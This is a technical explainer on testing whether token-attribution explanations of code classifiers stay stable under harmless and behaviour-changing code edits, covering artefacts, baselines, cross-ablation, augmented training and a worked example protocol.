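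A tester can check for an artefact by repeating the comparison with milder perturbations. Instead of deleting `/`, the explainer can cover it with a mask token or replace it with `*`, which keeps the code valid. It can also remove a whole statement or comment at a time. If the explanation changes after the edit under every kind of removal, unfamiliar fragments are a less likely cause. If it changes only under deletion, the tester should suspect an artefact. Recording what share of the reduced copies of each version still parse also helps, since a large gap means that the explainer tested the model under different conditions.

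Training on masked inputs makes fragments more familiar, but it produces a different model, and Robin's approximators are likewise separate networks.

Realistic replacements can also cause artefacts. Suppose the explainer fills the place of `/` with operators to which a language model assigns high probability, given the rest of the function. Suppose also that the classifier ignores comments and outputs 0.9 if `/` is present and 0.1 otherwise.

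| Comment | Chance that the filled-in operator is `/` | Average output | Score of `/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| return the average of the list | 90% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| return one number for the list | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Rewording the comment removes the word "average", which had helped the language model predict the missing operator, so `/` looks five times as important. The classifier treats the code identically in both cases.

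The same effect appears in the guarantee that Lin and colleagues proved for Shapley values:

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,\tilde x)\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\;g\;\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert,\qquad g=\begin{cases}L & \text{fixed or independently drawn replacements}\\ L+2BM & \text{replacements that fit the context}\end{cases}$$

$L$ limits how fast the model's output can change, $d$ is the number of features, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of replacements changes with the rest of the input. Context-dependent replacements therefore have a weaker guarantee against edits to the input, but because they keep the filled-in inputs realistic, they have a stronger guarantee against changes to the model.

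In practice the bound is too loose to certify an explanation of code. With 23 features, $L=1$ and an edit of length 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.1, but the bound allows the list of scores to move by 0.96. The proof also treats each feature as a single number, and $L$ is hard to calculate for a neural network. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. The result is still useful qualitatively, because it shows that the stability of these explanations depends on both the model's smoothness and the way the explainer fills gaps.

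### A poorly chosen baseline

The methods so far leave some doubt about whether the model itself responded to the edit. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, remove that doubt by using models that ignore a certain transformation by construction. One is a film review classifier that counts words and disregards their order, so shuffling the words in a review can't affect its reasoning.

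The correct behaviour of the explanation then follows from the model. If $g$ is the transformation, $f$ the model and $e$ the explainer, the model is invariant, and token scores should be equivariant:

$$f(gx)=f(x),\qquad e(gx)=g\,e(x)$$

Equivariance means that the scores move with the words. If "average" scores 0.4 in third place, it should still score 0.4 after a shuffle puts it fifth. Explanations that don't refer to positions, such as a list of influential training examples, should be invariant, meaning that they don't change. Any other change is an artefact. Crabbé and van der Schaar average the similarity between the expected and the actual explanation over many transformations, so a perfect explainer scores 1.

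Whether an explainer passes depends largely on its baseline. For integrated gradients, the reason takes only a few lines. Let $P$ be a reordering of the input for which $F(Pz)=F(z)$ for every $z$. The gradients then follow the reordering, so $\nabla F(Pz)=P\,\nabla F(z)$. The method adds up gradients along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input. If the reordering leaves the baseline unchanged, so that $Px'=x'$, then

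$$x'+\alpha(Px-x')=P\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$$

Each point on the new line is a reordered point from the old one, and the scores keep their values but appear in the new order. A baseline of identical blank tokens meets this condition. A random baseline generally doesn't, and two methods that use one, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, failed the test. In one case, a classifier gave a T-shirt image and a shifted copy exactly the same probability, but Gradient SHAP highlighted different parts of the shirt.

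A tester could build a code classifier that ignores variable names by replacing them with `V1`, `V2` and so on before the network receives the input. Renaming `xs` to `values` then makes no difference to the network. But suppose the explainer marks a name as missing by writing `values` in its place. In the original function, this turns `len(xs)` into `len(values)`, which introduces a second variable and may change the output. In the renamed function, it replaces `values` with itself, so the output stays the same and the token scores zero. A neutral mask token would avoid this artefact.

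The theory covers reversible transformations. Swapping two names from a fixed list qualifies, because a second swap undoes the first. Inserting dead code fits less easily because it changes the length of the input.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe repairing explanations that should be invariant by averaging them over many transformed copies of the input. They recommend this only for invariant models, since for any other model the average could mix explanations of different reasoning. The same method would work for token scores if the tester matched the tokens across the copies before averaging.

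An explainer that passes the test on a special classifier may not work on an ordinary one. When Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image models that were almost invariant to a transformation, the gradients lost much of their equivariance even though the predictions barely changed. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, because it shows that the explainer or the baseline produces artefacts, whereas after a pass, a change on the real code model could still be an artefact.

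### Tokens that can stand in for each other

In `mean`, the word "average" in the comment, the function's name and the division sign all suggest the same calculation. When tokens carry the same information, a model can use any of them, and an explainer has to divide the credit among them somehow.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a limit on rankings of such features, which the researchers also checked with the proof assistant Lean. It uses three definitions:

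- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model produced by retraining.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

The theorem assumes that for any two correlated features, training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must place either "average" or `/` above the other, and a stable one must keep that order for every retrained model. But at least one of those models gives more importance to the lower-ranked token, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

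The theorem concerns overall feature rankings across retrained models, so it gives no reason to expect a frozen model's explanation of a single input to change after a renaming. It does support Ju and colleagues' point, because each retrained model relies on its features to a different degree, and an explainer can therefore be accurate for every model and still produce contradictory rankings.

One option is to give up completeness and report ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages SHAP importance over separately trained models, and recommends using at least 25 models to keep the rate of reversed pairs below 1%. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it can't explain why one deployed model flagged `mean`.

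A related artefact can occur with a frozen model. Suppose a classifier can reach its verdict from either the word "average" or the function's name. It outputs 0.9 when it has at least one of them and 0.1 when it has neither. Shapley values divide the credit equally, 0.4 each. Removing one token at a time gives both a score of zero, because the other takes over. Greedy rationalization selects just one of them, and with real probabilities a tiny difference can decide which:

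| Version | "average" alone | Function's name alone | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.71 | "average" |
| After renaming `xs` | 0.70 | 0.71 | function's name |

The two rationales have no tokens in common, so their Jaccard index is zero, yet the classifier has hardly changed. The tester can check this by trying each rationale on the other version. If both rationales are sufficient in both versions, the tester should treat the tokens as substitutes and score them as a group.

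### Inserting text known not to change the output

Another way to measure artefacts is to insert irrelevant text and see how much credit it receives. Vitale and colleagues used this test on FeatureSHAP, the explainer that scores meaningful pieces of a prompt. FeatureSHAP first uses a language model to split a written prompt into pieces, or a parser to split code into statements. It then deletes different combinations of pieces and reruns the model being explained. It measures how similar each new output is to the original and calculates Shapley values from those similarities.

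For the test, Vitale and colleagues inserted a piece of text into each prompt. In the first experiment it was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and in the second it was a piece of another prompt from the same collection. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed the same, character for character. The inserted piece should then receive a score close to zero, out of a total of 1 for the whole prompt.

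The tests covered four models, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano. These are the ranges of the average scores for the inserted piece:

| Explainer | Code generation, nonsense | Code generation, borrowed | Summarization, nonsense | Summarization, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.009–0.025 | 0.017–0.049 | 0.017–0.035 |
| TokenSHAP (scores single tokens) | 0.044–0.102 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.041–0.097 | 0.049–0.123 |
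| GPT-5-mini, asked for scores | not tested | 0.014–0.028 | not tested | 0.022–0.031 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.146–0.170 | 0.173–0.194 | 0.163–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was zero for every model in both code generation and code summarization. Its summarization results were mixed only in comparison with GPT-5-mini, with a lower average for two of the four models and a higher average for the other two. GPT-5-mini could do well by detecting that a piece looked out of place, without any evidence of how the tested model had used it.

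The filter may explain much of FeatureSHAP's success. Vitale and colleagues write that they considered "only the essential feature combinations" to save computing time. If those are prompts with a single piece missing, removing the inserted piece restores the original prompt. The filter already ensures that this prompt gives the same output, so the measured effect would be close to zero by design. TokenSHAP wouldn't have this advantage, because it removes the inserted words one by one and leaves fragments of the sentence.

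When the explainer tests all combinations of the prompt's parts, inserted text may affect the output for some subsets even if it doesn't change the output for the complete prompt. For example, a borrowed instruction to sort a list may have no effect beside the real task, but it could determine the output once the explainer has deleted that task. A score above zero would then be correct by the definition of the Shapley value.

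The remaining prompts are also unusual because they are the ones where the model was least sensitive to extra text. For code generation, between 54 and 395 of the 1,140 prompts remained, depending on the model and the type of insertion.

The splitter can also produce artefacts. Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each unchanged prompt. On average, the most common way of splitting a prompt appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable prompts it appeared in only 20%. If the original and the rewritten version are split differently, the scores of their pieces aren't comparable. A tester should therefore split the original once and carry the boundaries over to the rewritten copy.

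In a stability test, the scores of the original tokens matter as much as the score of the inserted text. Suppose adding an unrelated ticket number to the comment leaves the classifier's probability at 0.9 but lowers the score of `/` by 0.06. If rewording the comment then lowered that score by 0.05, the change would be unremarkable.

### Cross-ablation

The checks so far test the explainer. Cross-ablation tests the model directly, by removing the newly highlighted token from both versions and comparing the effects. Take the earlier example in which rewording the comment as "compute the mean of the values" moved the highest score from `/` to "mean" but left the probability at 0.9. The counterpart of "mean" in the original is "average", so the tester removes "average" from the original and "mean" from the rewritten copy. With illustrative numbers, there are four possible results:

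| Original without "average" | Rewritten without "mean" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.45 | the model now relies on this word, so its reasoning has changed |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | the model relies on it in neither version, so the new score is an artefact |
| 0.46 | 0.45 | the model relied on it all along, and the first explanation missed it |
| 0.46 | 0.88 | the model has stopped relying on it, and both explanations were misleading |

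A single number captures the difference. If $t$ is the token in the original $x$ and $\tilde t$ its counterpart in the rewritten version $\tilde x$,

$$C=\big[p(y\mid\tilde x)-p(y\mid\tilde x\setminus\tilde t)\big]-\big[p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus t)\big]$$

In the first row, $C$ is 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44, and in the second it is 0.01. If the new token has no counterpart, as in a dead branch, the second bracket is zero. The tester should then repeat the procedure with the token that lost its high score. If replacing `/` lowers the probability by 0.8 in the original but by only 0.1 in the rewritten version, this confirms that the model relies on `/` less after the rewrite.

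A large drop in one version could also occur because removing a word leaves an input that is unfamiliar to the model. As a control, the tester can remove an unimportant word, such as "the", from both comments. If that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in the rewritten version, the drop after removing "mean" is weak evidence that the word itself matters. As a second control, the tester can replace "mean" with a mask token or a neutral word instead of removing it.

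Cross-ablation is not an independent judge of every explainer. Ju and colleagues point out that removing tokens and measuring the effect is itself an attribution method. They scored three explainers by altering words in different ways, and each explainer won under the alteration most like its own procedure (higher is better):

| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out (deletes a word) | Marg (substitutes likely words) | HEDGE (pads out other words) |
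|---|---|---|---|
| deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| pads out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

If the original explainer deleted one token at a time, cross-ablation by deletion would only repeat its calculation. The tester should remove tokens in a different way and check whether the conclusion holds. Even then, the result describes only how the model responds to a particular intervention, not its reasoning as a whole.

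Redundant tokens defeat the check in another way. In the rewritten version, "mean" occurs in the comment and again as the function's name. If the classifier can use either, removing one has almost no effect, and the result looks like an artefact. Removing both reveals the change. To keep the code valid, the tester replaces the function's name with `f` instead of deleting it:

| Removed | Original | Rewritten |
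|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| the comment word ("average" or "mean") | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| the function's name | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| both | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The last row shows that the rewritten comment and the function's name together support the verdict, which "average" and `mean` did not do before the rewrite. The second row alone would suggest that the model ignores the comment word.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since an input of 23 tokens has 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. The tester can start with likely substitutes, such as repeated words, all uses of one variable, or a comment and the line it describes. If the model can use a substitute that the tester didn't think of, the probability will stay high in both versions, and a real change in reasoning will still look like an artefact.

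## How training on augmented data changes explanations

Training on rewritten programs produces a second classifier, while cross-ablation keeps the original one fixed. The two classifiers may then have different but correct explanations for the same unedited `mean` function, because the first may rely on the word "average" in the comment and the second on the division sign.

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can change how an explanation ranks tokens, even when the training data stay the same. To separate this variation from the effect of augmentation, a tester should train several classifiers with augmentation and several without, then check whether explanations differ more between the two groups than within them.

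### Breaking a shortcut

Suppose that 100 training functions have "average" in a comment, and 90 of them lack the check for an empty list. A classifier can do well by associating the word with the missing check. Adding a copy of every function with renamed identifiers doesn't change this, because 180 of the 200 functions with "average" then lack the check, which is still 90%. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that refactored copies often brought limited and inconsistent gains in earlier studies, and this may be one reason why.

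A developer could instead copy the 90 faulty functions and insert the check in the copies, leaving the comments unchanged. Then only 90 of the 190 functions with "average", or 47%, lack the check. The word barely helps predict whether the check is missing, so the classifier has to learn something else.

In a related early experiment, Chen and Ji (2019, *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*) deleted sentiment words from training film reviews and gave the remaining text a separate label. One classifier's accuracy stayed at 85%, while its coherence score, roughly the share of LIME explanations whose words match the predicted sentiment, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. They used the same dictionary to choose the deleted words and to score the explanations, which favours the method, but a variant that chose the words by attacking the classifier still reached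 0.68. The score measures plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the words in the explanations.

For code, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, devised a more direct test. It checks whether a vulnerability detector needs the flaw in order to report one:

1. Take a program with a known flaw that the detector flags correctly.
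2. Remove large blocks of tokens, then smaller ones, down to single tokens.
3. Keep a cut only if the remaining program compiles, has no new flaw and is still flagged.
4. Stop when no single token can go without breaking these conditions.
5. Check whether the remaining program still contains the original flaw.

Ordinary recall is the share of flawed programs that the detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts only those whose smallest version keeps the flaw:

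$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{signal-aware recall}=\frac{TP'}{TP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of flawed programs that the detector flags, $FN$ the number it misses, and $TP'$ the number of flagged programs that pass the final check. These are the results for a graph neural network, which processes a program as a network of connected parts:

| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
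| s-bAbI (generated programs with buffer overflows) | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet (small test programs) | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The measure can overrate a detector. The search finds only one of a program's many possible smallest versions, so it may miss an even smaller one without the flaw. Of the 3,775 Juliet programs that another detector correctly flagged, 476 needed Windows files and wouldn't compile on the researchers' Linux system. The search couldn't shrink them, so they probably counted in the detector's favour.

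The measure can also be too strict. In one example, the search deleted the name `memcpy`, a function that copies memory, and left only its arguments in brackets. The resulting code compiles and copies nothing, but the detector still flagged it. The detector may have learned to rely on the wrong evidence, or it may have reacted to a line that no programmer would write.

### Training on simplified programs

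Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, used the same kind of reduction to create training data. They kept every intermediate program that compiled and had either only the original flaw or no flaw, and labelled each one as flawed or not. The detector was therefore trained on many short programs that differed by a few tokens, some with the flaw and some without.

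The largest percentage gain on s-bAbI came from a graph neural network whose original training set had almost 40,000 functions. After the researchers added half as many simplified programs, signal-aware recall reached almost 96% of ordinary recall. They report this as a 113% improvement, which implies a starting ratio of about 45%. Adding only 2% more programs did better than their other method, which presented training programs in order of complexity and gained 32%.

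Adding all the simplified programs, nearly ten times the size of the original training set, raised signal-aware recall on Juliet from 12.8% to 61.8%. Ordinary recall stayed near 99.9%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the change. On D2A, a dataset of real projects, the ratio of signal-aware to ordinary recall improved by only 13.3%.

The starting levels are low partly because the bug checker is stricter than the one used in 2020. The earlier procedure sometimes accepted a partial match with the faulty line, which would count the `memcpy` example as a success. With the more lenient check included, the Juliet figures are 48.4% before and 74.8% after, so the gain for the same detectors is about 1.5-fold instead of 4.8-fold.

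Adding ordinary programs didn't produce comparable gains on s-bAbI and produced none on Juliet, so more data alone can't explain the result. But this comparison doesn't rule out familiarity with token-reduced programs, which make up both the test inputs and the new, correctly labeled training data. The detector may have learned to classify these fragments without changing how it classifies complete programs. One could test this by repairing the flaw in a full-length program and checking whether the detector stops flagging it.

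*VISION* (2025) trains a vulnerability detector on varying proportions of original and counterfactual code, such as a safe function and a vulnerable version of it. It also measures the detector's attributions, including how much they vary within each class and how far apart they are between classes. These measures can show that training changed the explanations, but a separate check is needed to show that the explanations are correct. If the explanations always highlighted `memcpy` in vulnerable programs and `return` in safe ones, they would be consistent and well separated even if neither token determined whether a program was safe.

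### From symbols to words

Another approach is to search during training for the rewrites that mislead the model most. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, state the aim as

$$\min_w\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q\in Q^k} L\big(w,q(x),y\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for its error, and $Q^k$ for all sequences of $k$ meaning-preserving rewrites. The inner part looks for the most damaging sequence, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. This adversarial training should discourage reliance on anything that the rewrites can easily change.

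The first version of the paper also examined what the models relied on instead. The task was to predict a function's name from its body. The researchers calculated integrated gradients with 250 steps, grouped the input tokens into classes such as keywords, words and punctuation, and averaged the scores in each class. They reported that "semantic" features, in which they included keywords and words, had the highest scores in adversarially trained models.

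The results for py150, a collection of Python code, are less clear. The scores are multiplied by 100:

| Token class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Operators | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Punctuation | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Brackets | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Numbers | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The score for keywords rose and the score for brackets fell, as the claim would predict, but the score for words fell slightly and the score for punctuation doubled. On one of the Java datasets, the score for words barely changed, from 0.617 to 0.616. Scores from two models are also hard to compare. Integrated gradients must add up to the rise in the model's output over the baseline, so a more confident model can have higher scores in several token classes without any change in their relative importance.

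Individual word pairs suggest that the model may also have learned to rely on docstrings, because the rewrites left them unchanged. In Python code, some of the largest increases linked the input "writes" to the predicted word "write", "deletes" to "delete" and "gets" to "get". Such verbs typically open a docstring, although it isn't confirmed that these ones did. The rewrites changed other parts of the input by renaming variables, replacing `True` and `False` and adding print statements. Relying on docstrings would make the model more robust to renaming but more sensitive to a changed comment.

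A revised version of the paper, which uses stronger attacks and examines only robustness, finds that adversarial training makes models more robust. It no longer includes the claim about attributions, which is best treated as an early observation that later work still has to test.

A shift towards words isn't always desirable either. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, the two models that resisted misleading edits were versions of ContraBERT, trained with nine kinds of edit to code and comments, including renaming, reordering, dead code and back-translation. The paper attributes their robustness to stable features of style in syntax and structure, so the useful shift for this task would be away from variable names. The paper also compares average attribution scores, but it bases its conclusion about robustness on how rarely the attacks succeeded, which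 is only weak evidence about what the models use instead of names.

### Making deletion familiar

Training can also make an explainer's own edits less strange to the model. The fine-tuning step in greedy rationalization, called word dropout, teaches the model to predict each word $y_t$ from any subset $S$ of the earlier words:

$$\max_\theta\; E_{y}\,E_{S}\Big[\sum_t \log f_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{S<t}\big)\Big]$$

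Vafa and colleagues varied the length of the subsets used in training. If every subset of a 23-token input were equally likely, one with three tokens or fewer would appear only once in 4,096 draws on average. Rationales are often that short, so the model would rarely be trained on the fragments that the explainer uses most.

One test of the idea used an artificial language in which each string has 17 random bits, an equals sign and a final bit that matches the majority. A model shown only one of the random bits, a 1, should give a probability of about 0.60 that the final bit is 1. The model trained without dropout did not learn to account for this uncertainty and was too confident, while the one trained with dropout did learn to. Both models predicted complete strings equally well, so only tests on fragments could reveal the difference.

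Word dropout prepares a model for an explainer. Feature Perturbation Augmentation (FPA) prepares an image classifier for the test that judges the explainer. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, set random pixels and small squares to zero during training, since their test also sets pixels to zero. The test masks the pixels once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. The area between the two output curves is the explainer's fidelity score, and random explanations score about zero. These are the scores on photographs of food:

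| Explainer | Ordinary training | Training with FPA |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, keeping signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring signs | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad (averages squared gradients over noisy copies) | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Integrated gradients with signs looks far worse than squared SmoothGrad on the ordinary network, but it scores more than twice as high after FPA. Brocki and Chung explain that pixels with negative scores count against the predicted class, so masking them should raise the output. They say damage from the masking itself hides this rise on the ordinary network. Their explanation is plausible because the rise appeared after FPA on all three of their datasets. But FPA may also have changed how the network uses pixels, so that signed scores describe the new network better than the old one.

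FPA trains one network and uses it for the whole test, whereas remove-and-retrain masks the supposedly important features throughout the training data and then trains a new network. For the toy classifier, remove-and-retrain would mean deleting "average" from every comment. The new classifier could learn to use `/` instead and remain accurate, which would make "average" look unimportant even if the original classifier had relied on it.

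The training lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on the food photographs and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Brocki and Chung expect it to protect only against random masking, not against pixels chosen to mislead the network. Similarly, training a code model with mask tokens would not prepare it for deletions, which also move the remaining tokens.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the explanations themselves in training. They masked the tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and adjusted the model's attention, its internal weighting of tokens, to match those scores. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for integrated gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.43 and sufficiency from 0.41 to 0.49. Random explanations improved only from 0.19 to 0.22 on comprehensiveness and got worse on sufficiency,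 so greater tolerance of missing words doesn't explain the gain. But the training pushes the model to use the tokens that integrated gradients already scores highly, so the explanations may have become more faithful because the model changed to fit them.

In all these cases, the explanation describes the retrained model, so it may not apply if programmers keep using the original.

### Stable predictions without stable explanations

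Developers often use augmentation to keep predictions the same when the input changes. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested whether it also makes explanations more stable for image models. They trained networks from scratch with either a broad or a limited set of augmentations, then changed the brightness, hue or saturation of test images, or rotated, scaled or shifted them. When they rotated, scaled or shifted an image, they applied the same change to the original explanation before comparing it with the new one.

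Their score divides the stability of the explanation by the stability of the predicted class's probability, so a value below 1 means that the explanation is less stable than the prediction. These are some results for a ResNet50 network trained with broad augmentation:

| Explainer | Brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.468 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (most stable version) | 0.923 | 0.796 |
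| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation, which changes how gradients flow back, was very stable but did poorly when the researchers masked the pixels it ranked highest. Earlier work had found that it partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network, which would make its explanations stable for the wrong reason.

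Broad augmentation made almost no difference to the stability of explanations under changes in brightness, and Tětková and Hansen conclude that augmented training doesn't reduce the problem. However, the other networks were also trained with limited augmentation, consisting of random cropping with resizing, flipping and erasing, so they had already seen images at different scales and positions. Brightness is a cleaner comparison because the limited augmentation didn't include it.

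The result makes sense because ordinary augmented training scores the classifier's outputs, not which tokens it uses. If a classifier outputs 0.9 for both the original and the renamed `mean`, the loss does not push it to use the same tokens in both. Robin's training loss does penalise different selections, but it trains the explainer, not the classifier. None of the code experiments discussed here compares how much explanations change after a rewrite in classifiers trained with and without augmentation. Such a comparison would need explanations of both versions of each program from both kinds of classifier. Explaining only one version can show that augmentation changed the explanations, but not that it made them more stable.

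## A stability test from start to finish

A tester can combine the checks described so far into one protocol. The following example and its results are imaginary. A tester has 200 Python functions that, like `mean`, divide by the length of a list without checking whether it is empty. A classifier estimates the probability that this check is missing, and KernelSHAP explains the classifier's output.

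The tester applies four operations to each function:

| Operation | Example in `mean` | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `xs` becomes `values` | no |
| Comment back-translation | "return the average of the list" becomes "send back the mean of the list" | no |
| Dead branch | adds `if not True: return 0` | no |
| Repair | adds `if not xs: return 0` | yes |

Five versions of each operation give 200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 rewritten inputs. The dead branch and the repair each add six tokens in the same place, and only one of those tokens differs, so length can't explain a difference between their results.

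### The steps

1. Choose edits that shouldn't affect the model's answer and edits that should. Before looking at any explanation, fix the similarity measure and decide how much the output may change. Here the measure is rank-biased overlap, and an output counts as unchanged if the label stays the same and the probability moves by at most 0.05.
2. Check that each edit does what it should. Run every copy on several ordinary lists and on an empty one. Harmless edits must preserve the crash on the empty list, and repairs must remove it without changing the other results. Someone also has to read the back-translated comments.
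3. Record the classifier's output for each original and each copy.
4. Explain every input three times with different random seeds. The 4,200 inputs, including the originals, need 12,600 explanations.
5. Match the old tokens to the new ones, using a record that the editing tool kept.
6. Calculate the similarity between runs on the same input, and between runs on the original and runs on the copy.
7. Subtract the similarity across the edit from the similarity between reruns. The difference is the excess change.
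8. Use cross-ablation on pairs whose explanations clearly moved, and on a random sample of the others. Without that sample, the tester would never notice a change in the model that the explainer missed.
9. Report each operation separately, including how many functions it could change and how much it changed them.

Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) show how to automate much of the second step in *SCRBench*, a collection of Python programs with known edits. They accept an edit only if it changes the program's syntax tree and the tests finish within a time limit. A harmless edit must pass every test, and a behaviour-changing edit must fail at least one. They had to add a test to eight programs to catch changes that affect only unusual inputs.

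They also standardise each program's layout by parsing it and printing it again. This removes the comments, so a tester who studies them needs a tool that keeps them.

Long functions cause another problem, because CodeBERT can take in only 512 tokens. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, tested vulnerability detectors on pairs of Linux kernel functions, each a flawed function and its patched version. Both versions fitted within the limit in only 224 of 432 pairs. If a function is already close to the limit, adding a dead branch can push its last line out of the input, and the explanation changes because the model no longer receives that line. The tester should choose functions that leave room for the longest edit.

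*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) is a useful example to follow for the last step. It compares 13 groups of edits and reports, for each group, the share of programs it could change, the number of edits and the growth in length. Without these figures, a group of edits might look harmless only because it could rarely be applied.

### The results of the example

The tester gets these results, averaged over the 1,000 copies for each operation:

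| Operation | Unchanged outputs | Similarity between reruns | Similarity across the edit | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 930 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Comment back-translation | 880 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Dead branch | 860 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Repair | 310 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

For renaming, the excess change is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. A tester who ignored the reruns would have reported a change of 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, most of which is noise from KernelSHAP. For comment back-translation, the excess is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The rerun similarity for the last two operations is slightly lower because the table averages the originals, where reruns agree at 0.80, with the copies, which are longer and noisier and where reruns agree at 0.78.

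The tester then separates the copies by whether the output changed:

| Operation | Excess change, output unchanged | Excess change, output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Comment back-translation | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Dead branch | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Repair | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The explanation changes a great deal when the repair changes the classifier's verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation changes only a little more than it does after a dead branch is added. This is expected if the explainer responds to the model and not just to the edit.

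Back-translation results are harder to interpret. Suppose that in 390 of the 880 copies with an unchanged output, the explanation changed by more than 0.15 beyond the noise floor. Cross-ablation shows that the classifier relies on different tokens in 150 of these pairs and on the same tokens in 170. In the other 70, the result depends on whether the tester deletes or masks the tokens. The average of 0.25 therefore combines real changes in the model with artefacts, and the tester should report all three counts. The tester also checks 50 pairs whose explanations barely changed and finds four in which the classifier relies on different tokens, a change the explainer did not detect.

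### From results to conclusions

The conclusion depends on the harmless edits, the edits that should matter and the ablations together:

| After a harmless edit | After an edit that should matter | Cross-ablation of the harmless edit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no excess change | output and explanation both change | same effects in both versions | the explanation is stable and can respond to the model |
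| no excess change | output changes, explanation doesn't | any result | the explainer is probably insensitive |
| no excess change | neither output nor explanation changes | same effects in both versions | cannot tell whether the explainer would respond |
| excess change, same output | any result | different effects | the model relies on different tokens |
| excess change, same output | any result | same effects, even when likely substitutes are absent together | the change is probably an artefact |
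| excess change, same output | any result | depends on how the tester removes the tokens | cannot tell |
| excess change, different output | any result | not comparable | cannot tell, because the explanations account for different outputs |
| reruns barely agree | any result | any result | cannot tell until the explainer uses more samples |

Before calling an explainer insensitive, the tester should also check the sizes of the scores, because a rank-based measure can miss a change that lowers every score.

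A test may also be inconclusive because it includes too few functions. If the plausible range for the excess change is 0 to 0.20, the explanation could be perfectly stable or could change substantially.

### Why some edits should change the answer

An explainer that always highlights the same tokens would pass every test based on harmless edits, so detecting it requires an edit that changes the model's reasoning.

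The edit must change the answer to the question the model is asked, not just the program's behaviour. In `mean`, replacing `/` with `//` changes some results, but the function still crashes on an empty list. Replacing `/` with `*` makes it return 0 for an empty list, so a classifier that looks for the crash should change its verdict. *SCRBench* uses this kind of operator swap, and also swaps `and` and `or`, reverses comparisons, and negates a `True` or `False`.

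The tester also has to check that the edit affected the model. In *PatchCon*, Lu and colleagues trained CodeBERT to detect vulnerabilities and found that it gave the flawed and patched versions the same label in about 94% of pairs. It labelled both correctly in only 5%. If an explanation of this model stayed the same after the patch, the explanation might still be accurate, because the patch may not have affected the model.

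Their own detector, trained to separate such pairs, labelled both versions correctly in 33% of cases and reversed the labels in 12%. The 33% is much better than CodeBERT's result, but two independent coin flips would get both labels right 25% of the time. A tester could use the detector to study how explanations respond to a patch, but would have to analyse the pairs with correct, identical and reversed labels separately.

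*TREAT* (2025) found that top large language models also struggled to consistently distinguish flawed functions from their patched versions when the differences were subtle.

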